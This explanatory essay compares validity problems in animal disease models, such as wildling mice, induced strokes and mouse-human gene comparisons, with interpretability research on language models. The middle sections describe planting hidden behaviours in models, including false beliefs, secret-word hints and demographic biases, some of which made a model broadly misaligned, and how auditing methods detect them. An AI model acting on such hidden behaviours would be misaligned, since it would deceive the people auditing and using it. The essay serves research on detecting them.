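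The converted mice's bodies also came to resemble those of wildlings. In the colon, 1,422 genes differed in activity between converted and ordinary laboratory mice, but only two differed between converted mice and wildlings. When the researchers infected all three kinds with a gut bacterium, the converted mice and the wildlings lost less weight than the ordinary mice. However, some of the converted mice's antibodies and memory T cells stayed at laboratory levels, and these mice received the microbes only in the gut and only as adults.

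Runge and colleagues reasonably call it "plausible to hypothesize" that the converted mice would predict human responses better, but they did not retest any drug that had failed in people. The mice's resemblance to wildlings does not establish that they would predict the results of clinical trials.

### Two correct results in hindsight

Drude and colleagues suggest that wildlings could have prevented the two failed trials. This is possible, but two results are very little evidence of predictive validity. A model that matched the human result only 22% of the time would still match both about one time in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Rosshart and colleagues also knew the human results when they chose the treatments, so they could select cases where the immune system was likely to matter.

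A more serious gap is that both treatments had failed in people. Blocking TNF for septic shock would also fail in a mouse that no treatment could help, so its failure in wildlings is weak evidence that they predict human responses. The CD28 result is better evidence because the wildlings had an inflammatory reaction like the volunteers'. To show predictive validity, wildlings would also have to respond to treatments that work in people. Drugs that block TNF help many patients with rheumatoid arthritis, for example, so they should also help wildlings with a comparable arthritis.

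The best test would use drugs that have not yet reached patients. Researchers would record predictions based on wildlings and on conventional mice, run the human trials regardless, and count which predictions were right more often. It would be unethical to run the human trial for any drug that looked dangerous in either kind of mouse.

Drude and colleagues describe a more modest project at the Charité hospital in Berlin, planned for two years, to compare wildlings with conventional mice in models of influenza, kidney injury, Alzheimer's disease, cancer, stroke and other conditions. The teams must preregister every study and get help with randomisation and blinding. The project can show where results from the two kinds of mouse differ, but only human results can show which are right. Drude and colleagues accept that wildlings may not be the better choice for every disease.

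### The case for inducing disease

Experimenters induce diseases because they then know exactly what they did to the animal and when, and can change one thing at a time. A researcher who blocks an artery can treat one group after 10 minutes and another after four hours, and the difference in outcomes shows how much the delay matters. This is harder to measure in patients, because those who arrive late differ from those who arrive early in many other ways.

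Natural disease is also hard to find when researchers need it. Few young rodents have strokes, and waiting for old ones to have them is impractical. Some animals do naturally develop a useful equivalent of a human disease. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga mention horses, whose cartilage degenerates much as it does in people. But a laboratory can't keep as many horses as mice, and natural cases differ in age, severity and cause. These differences spread out the results, and the number of animals needed to detect an effect rises with the square of that spread. If natural cases vary twice as much as induced ones, the experiment needs four times as many animals.

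Natural exposure to microbes has similar drawbacks. *Embracing the heterogeneity of natural viruses in mouse studies* (Fiege and Langlois, 2022) describes experiments that house laboratory mice with mice from pet shops. About 22% of the laboratory mice die, and the survivors from several years of these experiments had 153 different combinations of infections. Researchers who use wild-caught mice may not even know the animals' ages.

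Repeatability is a weaker reason for clean housing than for inducing disease. Runge and colleagues point out that the microbes of conventional mice vary between suppliers and laboratories, and can change when the animals travel or get different bedding. A result that is easy to repeat in one building may therefore be impossible to repeat in another. Wild microbes are more varied but also more stable, so they might make results more repeatable across laboratories. The wildlings also show that researchers can combine some control with some realism by inducing a disease precisely in an animal with a more natural body.

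Inducing a disease works best when the experimenter can reproduce its actual cause. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga, otherwise severe critics of animal models, acknowledge some success with diseases caused by a defect in a single gene. Diseases that develop over decades, influenced by diet, ageing and other illnesses, are much harder to induce faithfully.

### Whether most animal models are bound to fail

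Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga divide the problems of external validity into two kinds. Researchers could overcome some of them by using older animals, adding other illnesses and starting treatment later. The rest come from differences between species that evolved separately for about 85 million years. Researchers cannot remove these differences, and because of the extrapolator's circle they cannot simply check which ones matter. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga therefore expect even decades of better experiments to improve prediction only "to some extent", and they state in the paper's subtitle that most animal models are bound to fail. Pound works for the Safer Medicines Trust, a charity that promotes tests based on human biology.

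Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga's main evidence is that stroke treatments did not carry over from animals to patients any more often after the STAIR standards were introduced. Gao and colleagues report that a few drugs meant to protect the brain have since shown benefits in Chinese trials, but the 2026 American stroke guideline still does not recommend using such drugs routinely. However, researchers largely ignored the STAIR standards, so the lack of improvement does not show that following them would fail. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga say that the quality of stroke experiments remained poor, and most of the experiments supporting NXY-059, the drug that supposedly met the standards, did not report randomisation.

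The reaction to TGN1412 is harder to attribute to a fixed difference between species. A year after it was presented as a species difference, Rosshart and colleagues produced a similar inflammatory reaction in mice by changing the animals' microbes. At least part of the apparent species difference was probably a difference in living conditions, which researchers can change. Nobody can be sure in advance which differences are fixed and which come from living conditions.

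The wildling results don't refute the whole argument. An inflammatory reaction may come from different mechanisms in mice and humans. Rosshart and colleagues also knew which reaction to look for only because six people had already suffered it, which is the extrapolator's circle again. Before 2006, a laboratory with both wildlings and conventional mice would have had conflicting predictions and no proof of which was right, although the conflict alone would have been a reason for more caution.

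The conclusion that animal models can never be fully valid is therefore sound but weak, because no model is fully valid. The claim that most are bound to fail is much stronger, and it depends on how much the repairs would improve prediction, which nobody has measured. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga would rather spend the money on human cells and organs-on-chips, small devices that reproduce some functions of a human organ. Both avoid the difference between species, but they leave out most of the body and the lifelong exposure to microbes that changed how the wildlings responded.

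## Toy tasks, planted behaviours and what networks learn by themselves

Researchers who study networks also create artificial versions of what they want to understand, using either toy models or planted-behaviour models. In a toy model, the task, data and network are all artificial, so the model may lack whatever causes the same phenomenon in a language model. A planted-behaviour model is artificial only in its behaviour, but the training used to plant that behaviour may leave traces in the network that learning it naturally would not.

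### Why a small network overlaps its features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the best-known toy model to explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they proposed that a network with more features than neurons stores them in overlapping patterns, which they called superposition.

The network receives a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Most are zero at any moment, because most features are rare. Few words in ordinary text refer to Martin Luther King, for example. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

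h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to the more important features.

In the smallest case, the network has only one number in which to store two equally important features. It could keep one feature and drop the other. It could also store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. If both features are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

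Suppose each feature is present with probability p and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. Overlapping the features gives an average squared error of p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present. Dropping one gives p/3 − p²/4, even if the network always outputs the missing feature's average value. When p is 0.1, these errors are 0.003 and 0.031, so dropping one produces about nine times as much error. When both features are always present, the errors are 0.33 and 0.08, so overlapping produces four times as much.

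Larger toy networks followed the same pattern. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features if all five were always present. It stored four as two opposite pairs when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five as the corners of a pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time. The changes between arrangements were sudden. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and distinguishes partial representation, where the network overlaps some features and drops others, from full representation, where it keeps them all. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so a large network could in principle store far more features than it has dimensions.

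The hidden numbers in these first networks were not neurons in any useful sense, because one could rotate the whole hidden layer, adjust W to match, and get exactly the same outputs. The residual stream of a transformer can be rotated in a similar way. But an MLP applies a function like ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks with 40 such neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. A clean solution needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it would handle only 20 features. When the features were common, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was present in only one in a thousand inputs, every neuron served many features. At frequencies in between, many neurons had one main feature and some weaker ones, which resembled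 what researchers had seen in language models.

Features in language can be much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues guessed that their own names made up far fewer than one in a million tokens. If language models worked like the toy networks, most of their neurons would be mixtures of unrelated features. Researchers would have to untangle the mixtures before they could list a model's features and check whether any served deception. Many tried to do this with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a model's activations into a larger set of cleaner features. Elhage and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

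### What neurons in language models do

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that neurons in language models are much cleaner than the toy networks implied. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October, estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

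In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs while adding a single concept. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

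*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons in another Qwen model had either one role or one that far outweighed the others, though some had several unrelated roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The share that can be switched off varies a lot between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons active, rather than 7.8%, to stay within the same error. This is a reason to doubt that only a few neurons matter at a time, but it isn't evidence that each neuron has several roles.

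Researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to trace circuits either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

### How much of the prediction survives

The new evidence counts against one part of the prediction, that most MLP neurons in language models are arbitrary mixtures of unrelated features. It doesn't change the toy model's arithmetic, which shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if the features are rare enough.

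The evidence also doesn't count against superposition in the residual stream, and may support it. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, all of which write into a residual stream of only 768 numbers. If most neurons in such a model have distinct jobs, their outputs must overlap in the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

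In the toy networks, a neuron had one main feature and weaker secondary ones that were unrelated to it. Cammarata also finds weaker secondary features, but they are usually related to the main one. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of their neurons for each token. Cammarata found the neurons in these models about as clean as those in ordinary ones. This doesn't support the prediction, but if neurons in ordinary models are already clean, those in mixture-of-experts models could only be slightly cleaner.

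Cammarata's work on image networks suggests where the toy model went wrong. Much early interpretability research used the image network InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. The leading explanation became superposition, in which a network mixes unrelated concepts in the same neurons to save space. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer. Smaller versions of the improved network used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

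If Cammarata is right, both networks had neurons that looked like mixtures, but for different reasons, so the toy network had face validity as a model of InceptionV1 but lacked construct validity. The invented data may partly explain the difference. In the main experiments the features were independent of one another, so the network had no related concepts to merge. Elhage and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which pairs of features always appeared together, and the network merged some of those pairs when it was short of space, unless the features were very rare. This merging is closer to what happened with the cars.

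It is unclear how far the neuron findings extend. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters. But in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories can check their closed models, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

### Why researchers plant behaviours

To test whether an interpretability method can expose a hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. They rarely have this knowledge when a model develops behaviours by itself. If the method finds nothing in such a model, there may be nothing to find, or the method may have missed something. If it finds something, researchers may have no independent way to check the result.

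When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check whether a method identifies it correctly and compare several methods on the same model. They can also control when and how often the behaviour appears, and they usually have the original model for comparison. These are strong reasons for planting behaviours, much like the reasons for blocking a rat's artery instead of waiting for it to have a stroke. But a method's success on a planted behaviour is evidence that it can find naturally acquired ones only if it would find both in the same way.

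### The traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It is narrow if all the examples concern one subject, as they do in most planted-behaviour models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 such models, built on language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as ones about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and became misaligned more generally as a result. Another six gave hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

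The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. This average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning: when they translated it into tokens, between 20 and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to that subject. When they added a multiple of it to the activations of a model fine-tuned on cake baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write out a baking method.

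An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. When it had information from these differences and could ask the model five questions, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. With 50 questions but without that information, it did so for only 39%.

Minder and colleagues think that this trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always representing "this is about cakes", whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested, and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the third, because its activations had changed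 so much that replacing almost any part of them made predictions worse.

Mixing ordinary text into the training removes the shortcut. A model that always represents cakes predicts a news story badly, so it has to represent them only when the text is about them. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one of the Llama models.

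Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into an assistant left few or no traces. An interpretability method that does well on narrowly trained models may therefore do much worse on a behaviour that emerged from ordinary training, because the method can succeed by detecting the narrow training itself. Animal researchers had the same problem with Parkinson's disease, where a drug could succeed by blocking the injury that produced the symptoms.

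### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much results depend on the way researchers plant a behaviour. They trained 61 models with about one billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, or mentioning submarines in any military context.

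The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. Six of these came from three kinds of training, each applied after the model's normal training, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The first used conversations that displayed the quirk. The second used documents that brought the quirk in indirectly, such as news articles and advertisements. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

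The seventh was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's normal training includes a DPO stage, and its developers have published the data. Szablewski and colleagues altered some of that data to fit the quirk and reran the stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else in the data.

A model that mentions submarines more often is easier to detect, however it learned to do so. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of the realistic version. They also checked that the quirks rarely appeared where they didn't belong. Some of the submarine models showed the quirk in ordinary conversation, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

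They then tried four interpretability methods. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens translates activations directly into tokens, and the Jacobian lens is a variant that works better in early layers. The fourth method adds activation differences while the model writes, as Minder and colleagues had done. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, but dropped them from the main comparison because they produced so little useful information.

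Success varied widely between models that showed the same quirk equally often. The best training method for one quirk was often not the best for another, and the ranking of methods sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma. For oracles and steering, the realistic version was almost always the hardest or second hardest to interpret. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so randomness in training probably doesn't explain the variation. However, the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

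They also made 96 further models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Each student started as a clean model of the other design, so a Gemma student learned from an OLMo teacher or the reverse. The oracles found the quirks much less often in the students:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
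| Direct training, realistic version only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data have an unnatural style, which makes the directly trained models easier to read. A student trains only on its teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in otherwise ordinary text. If they are right, part of the 41.1% reflects the style of the data rather than the quirk.

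Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with oracles, it made detection substantially harder in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the results of Minder and colleagues, but their mixed models had absorbed the false facts less well, so some of the drop in detection may have come from a weaker behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. They also used different training methods and different unrelated data, some of which contained many duplicates.

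The methods generally worked best when a model could be compared with its original version. An auditor of a frontier model may have no version without the suspected behaviour, so even the low figures in the table could overstate how well the methods would work there. But the models were small and the quirks harmless, and nobody knows whether deception in a large model would be harder or easier to find.

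Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each interpretability method on models that acquired a behaviour in many different ways, including by distillation. Even a faultless experiment on a single model with a planted behaviour is too weak a basis for general claims.

### Criteria for planted-behaviour models

Even when two models show a behaviour equally often, one may be badly damaged. In the cake family, two models showed the quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for deciding whether such a model is realistic enough:

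1. The behaviour should appear reliably when its trigger is present, and not when the trigger is absent.
2. The model should keep its original abilities. Wang and colleagues measure its general knowledge, its knowledge of the relevant field and the quality of its conversation.
3. Its outputs and activations should look natural. Another model should be unable to distinguish its written reasoning from the original's, and activation differences on unrelated text should not reveal what it learned.

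All eleven earlier projects reviewed had measured how often the behaviour appeared. Four had partly measured the quality of ordinary conversation, and none had measured it fully.

Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to 80 existing models with a hidden decision rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. The developers had trained these models to answer with a single "yes" or "no". On a scale where 100% matches the original model, the models scored 85.7% for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO reversed much of this decline.

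The damage affects what interpretability methods find. Among 19 models from the Lottery, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage could therefore make a method look worse than it is, while the traces of narrow training make it look better. Researchers can't correct for both by assuming planted behaviours are always easier to find than natural ones. ALS researchers had a similar problem when mice died of infections, because those deaths could hide a drug's effect or create a false one.

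Wang and colleagues also built new models from Llama 3.1 8B, each with a demographic bias that a medical model might pick up. One tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, one chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and one chose low doses for Asian patients. Training with DPO preserved more medical knowledge than training directly on the biased answers. Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the style of the added data. With one data set, bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original. Mixing wasn't needed to make the activations look natural, because they already did without it.

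The team therefore advises against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, but Minder and colleagues advise using as much unrelated data as possible. Both recommendations can be right, because Minder and colleagues mixed web text into synthetic documents that left strong traces, while the medical models had hardly any traces to begin with.

A better repair was to average the parameters of the biased model with those of the original:

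W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_biased

The model is the original at q = 0 and fully biased at q = 1. In one model biased by age, the bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while the other scores moved closer to the original's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too rare for the model to be useful.

It is less clear whether the criteria predict how easily an auditor will find a bias. Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models. Better medical knowledge went with more evidence of bias in the Jacobian lens among models with the racial bias (a correlation of 0.49), while better conversation went with less evidence among those with the gender bias (−0.40). A high score on the criteria therefore doesn't show whether a model will be an easy or a hard test. The team acknowledges that these results are only correlations.

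The criteria rest on the assumption that a realistic model closely resembles its original. This is sensible for ruling out obvious damage, but ordinary training can also change a model greatly. A model that learned to deceive during months of training might differ from its earlier version in many ways that would be faults under these criteria.

### Where the comparison with induced disease breaks down

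Some of these tools have no counterpart in animal research. A biologist cannot subtract a healthy mouse from a sick copy of itself. The equivalent subtraction between networks exposes the traces of narrow training, so the access that makes networks easy to study also makes some planted behaviours too easy to find. Biologists also cannot average a sick mouse with a healthy one to get an animal with the disease but less of the collateral damage, or pass a disease to another species through a written record of the first animal's behaviour.

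A planted behaviour may also use parts that the model developed by itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A naturally acquired behaviour would probably draw on the same neurons, so planted behaviours have some construct validity. They also found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours, but in fine-tuned models, where the training method may have made the behaviours easier to find.

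The most serious difference is that researchers who plant a hidden behaviour in a network have few confirmed natural cases to compare it with, because they need interpretability methods to find such cases. Stroke researchers can compare their rats with thousands of stroke patients, which is how they learned that the rats were too young and were treated too early. Interpretability researchers can show that a model with a planted behaviour is damaged or too easy to read, but they can't yet measure how closely a good one resembles a model that learned the behaviour by itself.

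## What shared genes and pathways predict about drug responses

Biologists who expect a drug to work the same way in mice and people often rely on the relevant genes having stayed similar as the two species evolved.

A gene or process is conserved if it has changed little in two species since their last common ancestor. Orthologs are corresponding genes in different species. *From beer to breadboards* (2024) quotes the biologist Eugene Koonin's definition of them as genes that come from a single gene in the species' last common ancestor. This definition concerns descent, so the claim that two orthologs do the same job is a further hypothesis, though often a good one. A pathway is a set of molecules that act on one another to produce a result, such as an immune cell releasing cytokines after it detects bacteria.

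### From a shared pathway to a shared response

The usual inference is that if a pathway is conserved, a drug that acts on it in mice will act the same way in people. This requires more than a shared gene:

1. The drug has to act on the human version of the protein, and not mainly on something else.
2. The protein has to be present in the same cells at the same time.
3. The protein has to affect the same partners further down the pathway.
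4. No other pathway may compensate for the drug's effect in one species only.

Any of these conditions can fail. The genes for Trk receptors, which respond to growth factors in the nervous system, are highly conserved across mammals. Even so, *Small-Molecule Trk Agonists* (2025) warns that a drug might act on these receptors in mice but mostly on other targets in humans.

*When orthologs diverge between human and mouse* (Gharib and Robinson-Rechavi, 2011) collects examples of the other failures. TDP1, a protein that helps repair DNA, sits in the cytoplasm of human cells but in the nucleus of mouse cells. A mutation in its gene is linked to a movement disorder in people but has no clear effect in mice. P-selectin helps white blood cells attach to the walls of blood vessels. The cytokine TNF raises its production in mice but not in people, so a drug that blocks TNF could reduce P-selectin in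 mice by a route that people lack. The timing of gene activity can also differ. Cells keep some antiviral genes always active and switch others on only after an infection. *Evolutionary divergence of induced versus constitutive antiviral gene expression levels* (2025) finds that the balance of the two differs between primates and rodents.

The gene GSK3 shows how much a protein's effects depend on the other proteins it interacts with. Disrupting it affects the response to nutrients and stress in yeast, the division of the body into segments in insects, and the shape of the face in mice. It is harder to demonstrate that one gene compensates for the loss of another. But more than 20% of the genes that people can't live without are dispensable in mice, possibly because another mouse gene takes over, much as backup heads in GPT-2 small do when other heads are disabled.

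Gharib and Robinson-Rechavi estimate that differences in gene activity, in how cells assemble a gene's product, and in the effects of mutations each affect roughly 10 to 20% of ortholog pairs. A pathway has many genes, so it can easily include one that differs. If 15% of pairs differed and the differences fell at random, a pathway of ten genes would have about an 80% chance of containing at least one gene that differs (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

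### The dispute over inflammation

Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, tested whether orthologs in people and mice respond alike to the same kind of injury. They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 patients with burns, and four healthy volunteers given a low dose of endotoxin, and compared it with gene activity in mice that had an injury, a burn or a dose of endotoxin. They had mouse data for 4,918 of the genes whose activity changed significantly and at least twofold in people.

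The main measure was R², which shows how well a straight line predicts the changes in one group from those in another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Injuries and burns had almost the same effects in people, with an R² of 0.91 and 97% of genes changing in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and only 47 to 63% of genes changed in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

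Species differences may not fully explain why the mice matched the patients so poorly. Burns covered 53% of the typical patient's skin but only 25% of a mouse's. The patients also received drugs, surgery and transfusions that the mice did not, which may have made burn and injury patients look more alike than their wounds alone would have. The volunteers, who had no such treatment, matched the patients less closely (R² of 0.47), though still much better than the mice did. The mice had also lived in ordinary laboratory housing, which changes their immune responses.

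Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They used only genes that changed significantly in both species, and found that 77 to 93% of these changed in the same direction. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the genes instead of the sizes of the changes, was 0.43 to 0.68. Squaring it for comparison with R² gives 0.18 to 0.46, so the two results are closer than they look, but still far apart.

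*Pick one* (2014) quotes Takao and Miyakawa as blaming the earlier failure on "inappropriately biased methodologies". Shay, Lederer and Benoist sided with them in *Genomic responses to inflammation in mouse models mimic humans* (2015), calling the original analysis a comparison of apples with oranges. Shay's team had earlier compared mouse and human immune cells directly and had trouble finding convincing differences, according to Harvard Medical School's *comparing mouse human immune systems*. Some of the differences it did find were only in when a gene became active.

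### How the choice of genes can decide the result

The rule for selecting genes can alone produce both answers. In the invented data below, +1 means a gene's activity doubled, +2 that it quadrupled, and −1 that it halved. A gene counts as changed if its activity at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Invented gene | Change in patients | Change in mice | Changed in both species? |
|---|---|---|---|
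| A | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| B | +1 | +2 | Yes |
| C | −1 | −2 | Yes |
| D | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| E | +4 | −0.5 | No |
| F | +4 | −0.5 | No |
| G | −4 | +0.5 | No |
| H | −4 | +0.5 | No |

All eight genes changed in patients. Across the eight, R² is exactly 0, the rank correlation is −0.02, and half of the genes moved in the same direction in both species. If we use the same measurements but keep only genes A to D, which changed in both species, the rank correlation is 0.6 and all four genes moved in the same direction in both.

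Both rules are valid, but they measure different things. Selecting genes that changed in patients shows how much of the human response the mice reproduce, which in these data was very little. Selecting genes that changed in both species shows whether those genes moved in the same direction, and most of them did. Selection alone doesn't explain this agreement, because if the changes in mice and people were unrelated, and rises were as common as falls, only about half of these genes would have moved in the same direction. But the second rule leaves out every gene that changed only in people, and a mouse experiment can't identify those genes.

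A drug developer usually starts with a result in mice and wants to know whether it will recur in people. Seok and colleagues also tried selecting genes by their response in mice, which raised the mouse correlations only slightly, to an R² of 0.22 at most. *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models* (Seok, 2015) reports better results for a single type of cell, the macrophage, an immune cell that engulfs invaders. Of the genes that changed significantly in mouse macrophages exposed to endotoxin, 69% changed in the same direction in human ones. The figure rose to 78% when Seok gave less weight to genes that had behaved differently in an earlier comparison of the two species.

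Agreement was much lower for new responses. In one test, some genes in mouse cells changed in one direction after 6 hours and in the opposite direction after 24. Only 21% of these genes reversed in the same way in human cells. The correction raised this to 30%, a larger proportional gain than before.

### Pathways compared as a whole

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, avoided selecting individual genes by using gene set enrichment analysis. This method ranks all the measured genes from the largest rise to the largest fall, then goes down the list, raising a running score at each gene that belongs to a given pathway and lowering it at each gene that doesn't. If the pathway's genes cluster near the top, the score climbs higher than chance would explain, even if no single gene changed much.

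They applied this to inflammatory pathways in eight human and nine mouse studies, and calculated how well the pathways that changed in one study predicted those that changed in another:

| Studies compared | Average predictive value | Comparisons with more overlap than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 61% | 96% |
| Human with mouse | 48% | 57% |
| Mouse with mouse | 44% | 47% |

The mouse studies matched the human studies about as well as they matched other mouse studies, so a single figure for how well "the mouse" reproduces human inflammation means little. Mice that were injected with *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria or had their bowel punctured matched most of the human studies, with an average predictive value of 62%. Mice fed endotoxin through a tube did not match them at all. Weidner and colleagues picked the good models after seeing the results, so 62% is probably too high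 for new studies.

When Takao and Miyakawa's rule was extended to more data, 121 of 137 comparisons came out significant. Because nearly every model passes this test, it is not much use for choosing between them.

Later studies of endotoxin mostly find partial agreement between species. Rosier, Fernandez Nuñez and colleagues (2022), in *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model Reflects Transcriptional Response*, found that genes that became more active in mice tended to do so in human cells too, but found no such overlap for genes that became less active. *Catalogue of LPS-induced transcriptional changes across vertebrates* (2026) examined 1,036 human genes that respond to endotoxin and found that 39% of them also responded in a typical data set from another mammal. When all the mammals were merged, the figure was 92%. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a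 gene counts if it responded in any of the data sets. Five data sets that each contained a random 39% of the genes would together include 92% of them.

Even a well-matched pathway may be the wrong one to block. Seok and colleagues counted nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to suppress inflammation in critically ill patients, and every trial failed. Weidner and colleagues point out that sepsis also involves a phase in which the immune system is dangerously weak, so suppressing inflammation may not be enough, even if mice reproduce the inflammation faithfully.

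### Human genes in yeast

Replacing a gene with its ortholog tests conservation much more directly than comparing gene activity does. Science News reports that Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin did this in 2015 with baker's yeast, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about a billion years ago. They chose 414 genes that yeast needs to survive, shut each one down, supplied the human version, and checked whether the yeast still grew.

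The human gene worked in 176 cases, or 43%. Including swaps published by other laboratories raises the share to 47%. Similarity between the two proteins helped predict success only when it was very high or very low. Most pairs shared 20 to 50% of their amino acids, and in that range similarity was a poor predictor.

The pathway a gene belonged to was a better predictor. Genes that work together tended to be either all replaceable or all irreplaceable. In the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in people, a close relative of it in yeast), 17 of 19 genes could be replaced. In three groups of proteins, two of which prepare DNA for copying, none of the 13 genes could be. This clustering also changes the earlier estimate for a pathway of ten genes, because if differences cluster, more pathways have none and the others have several.

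A human protein can fail to replace its yeast counterpart even when both species carry out the same process, such as copying DNA. Often the human protein doesn't fit the yeast proteins it has to work with. In the proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins, 21 of 28 human parts worked in yeast, and the ones that failed were mostly in contact with each other. One of these worked after a single amino acid was changed.

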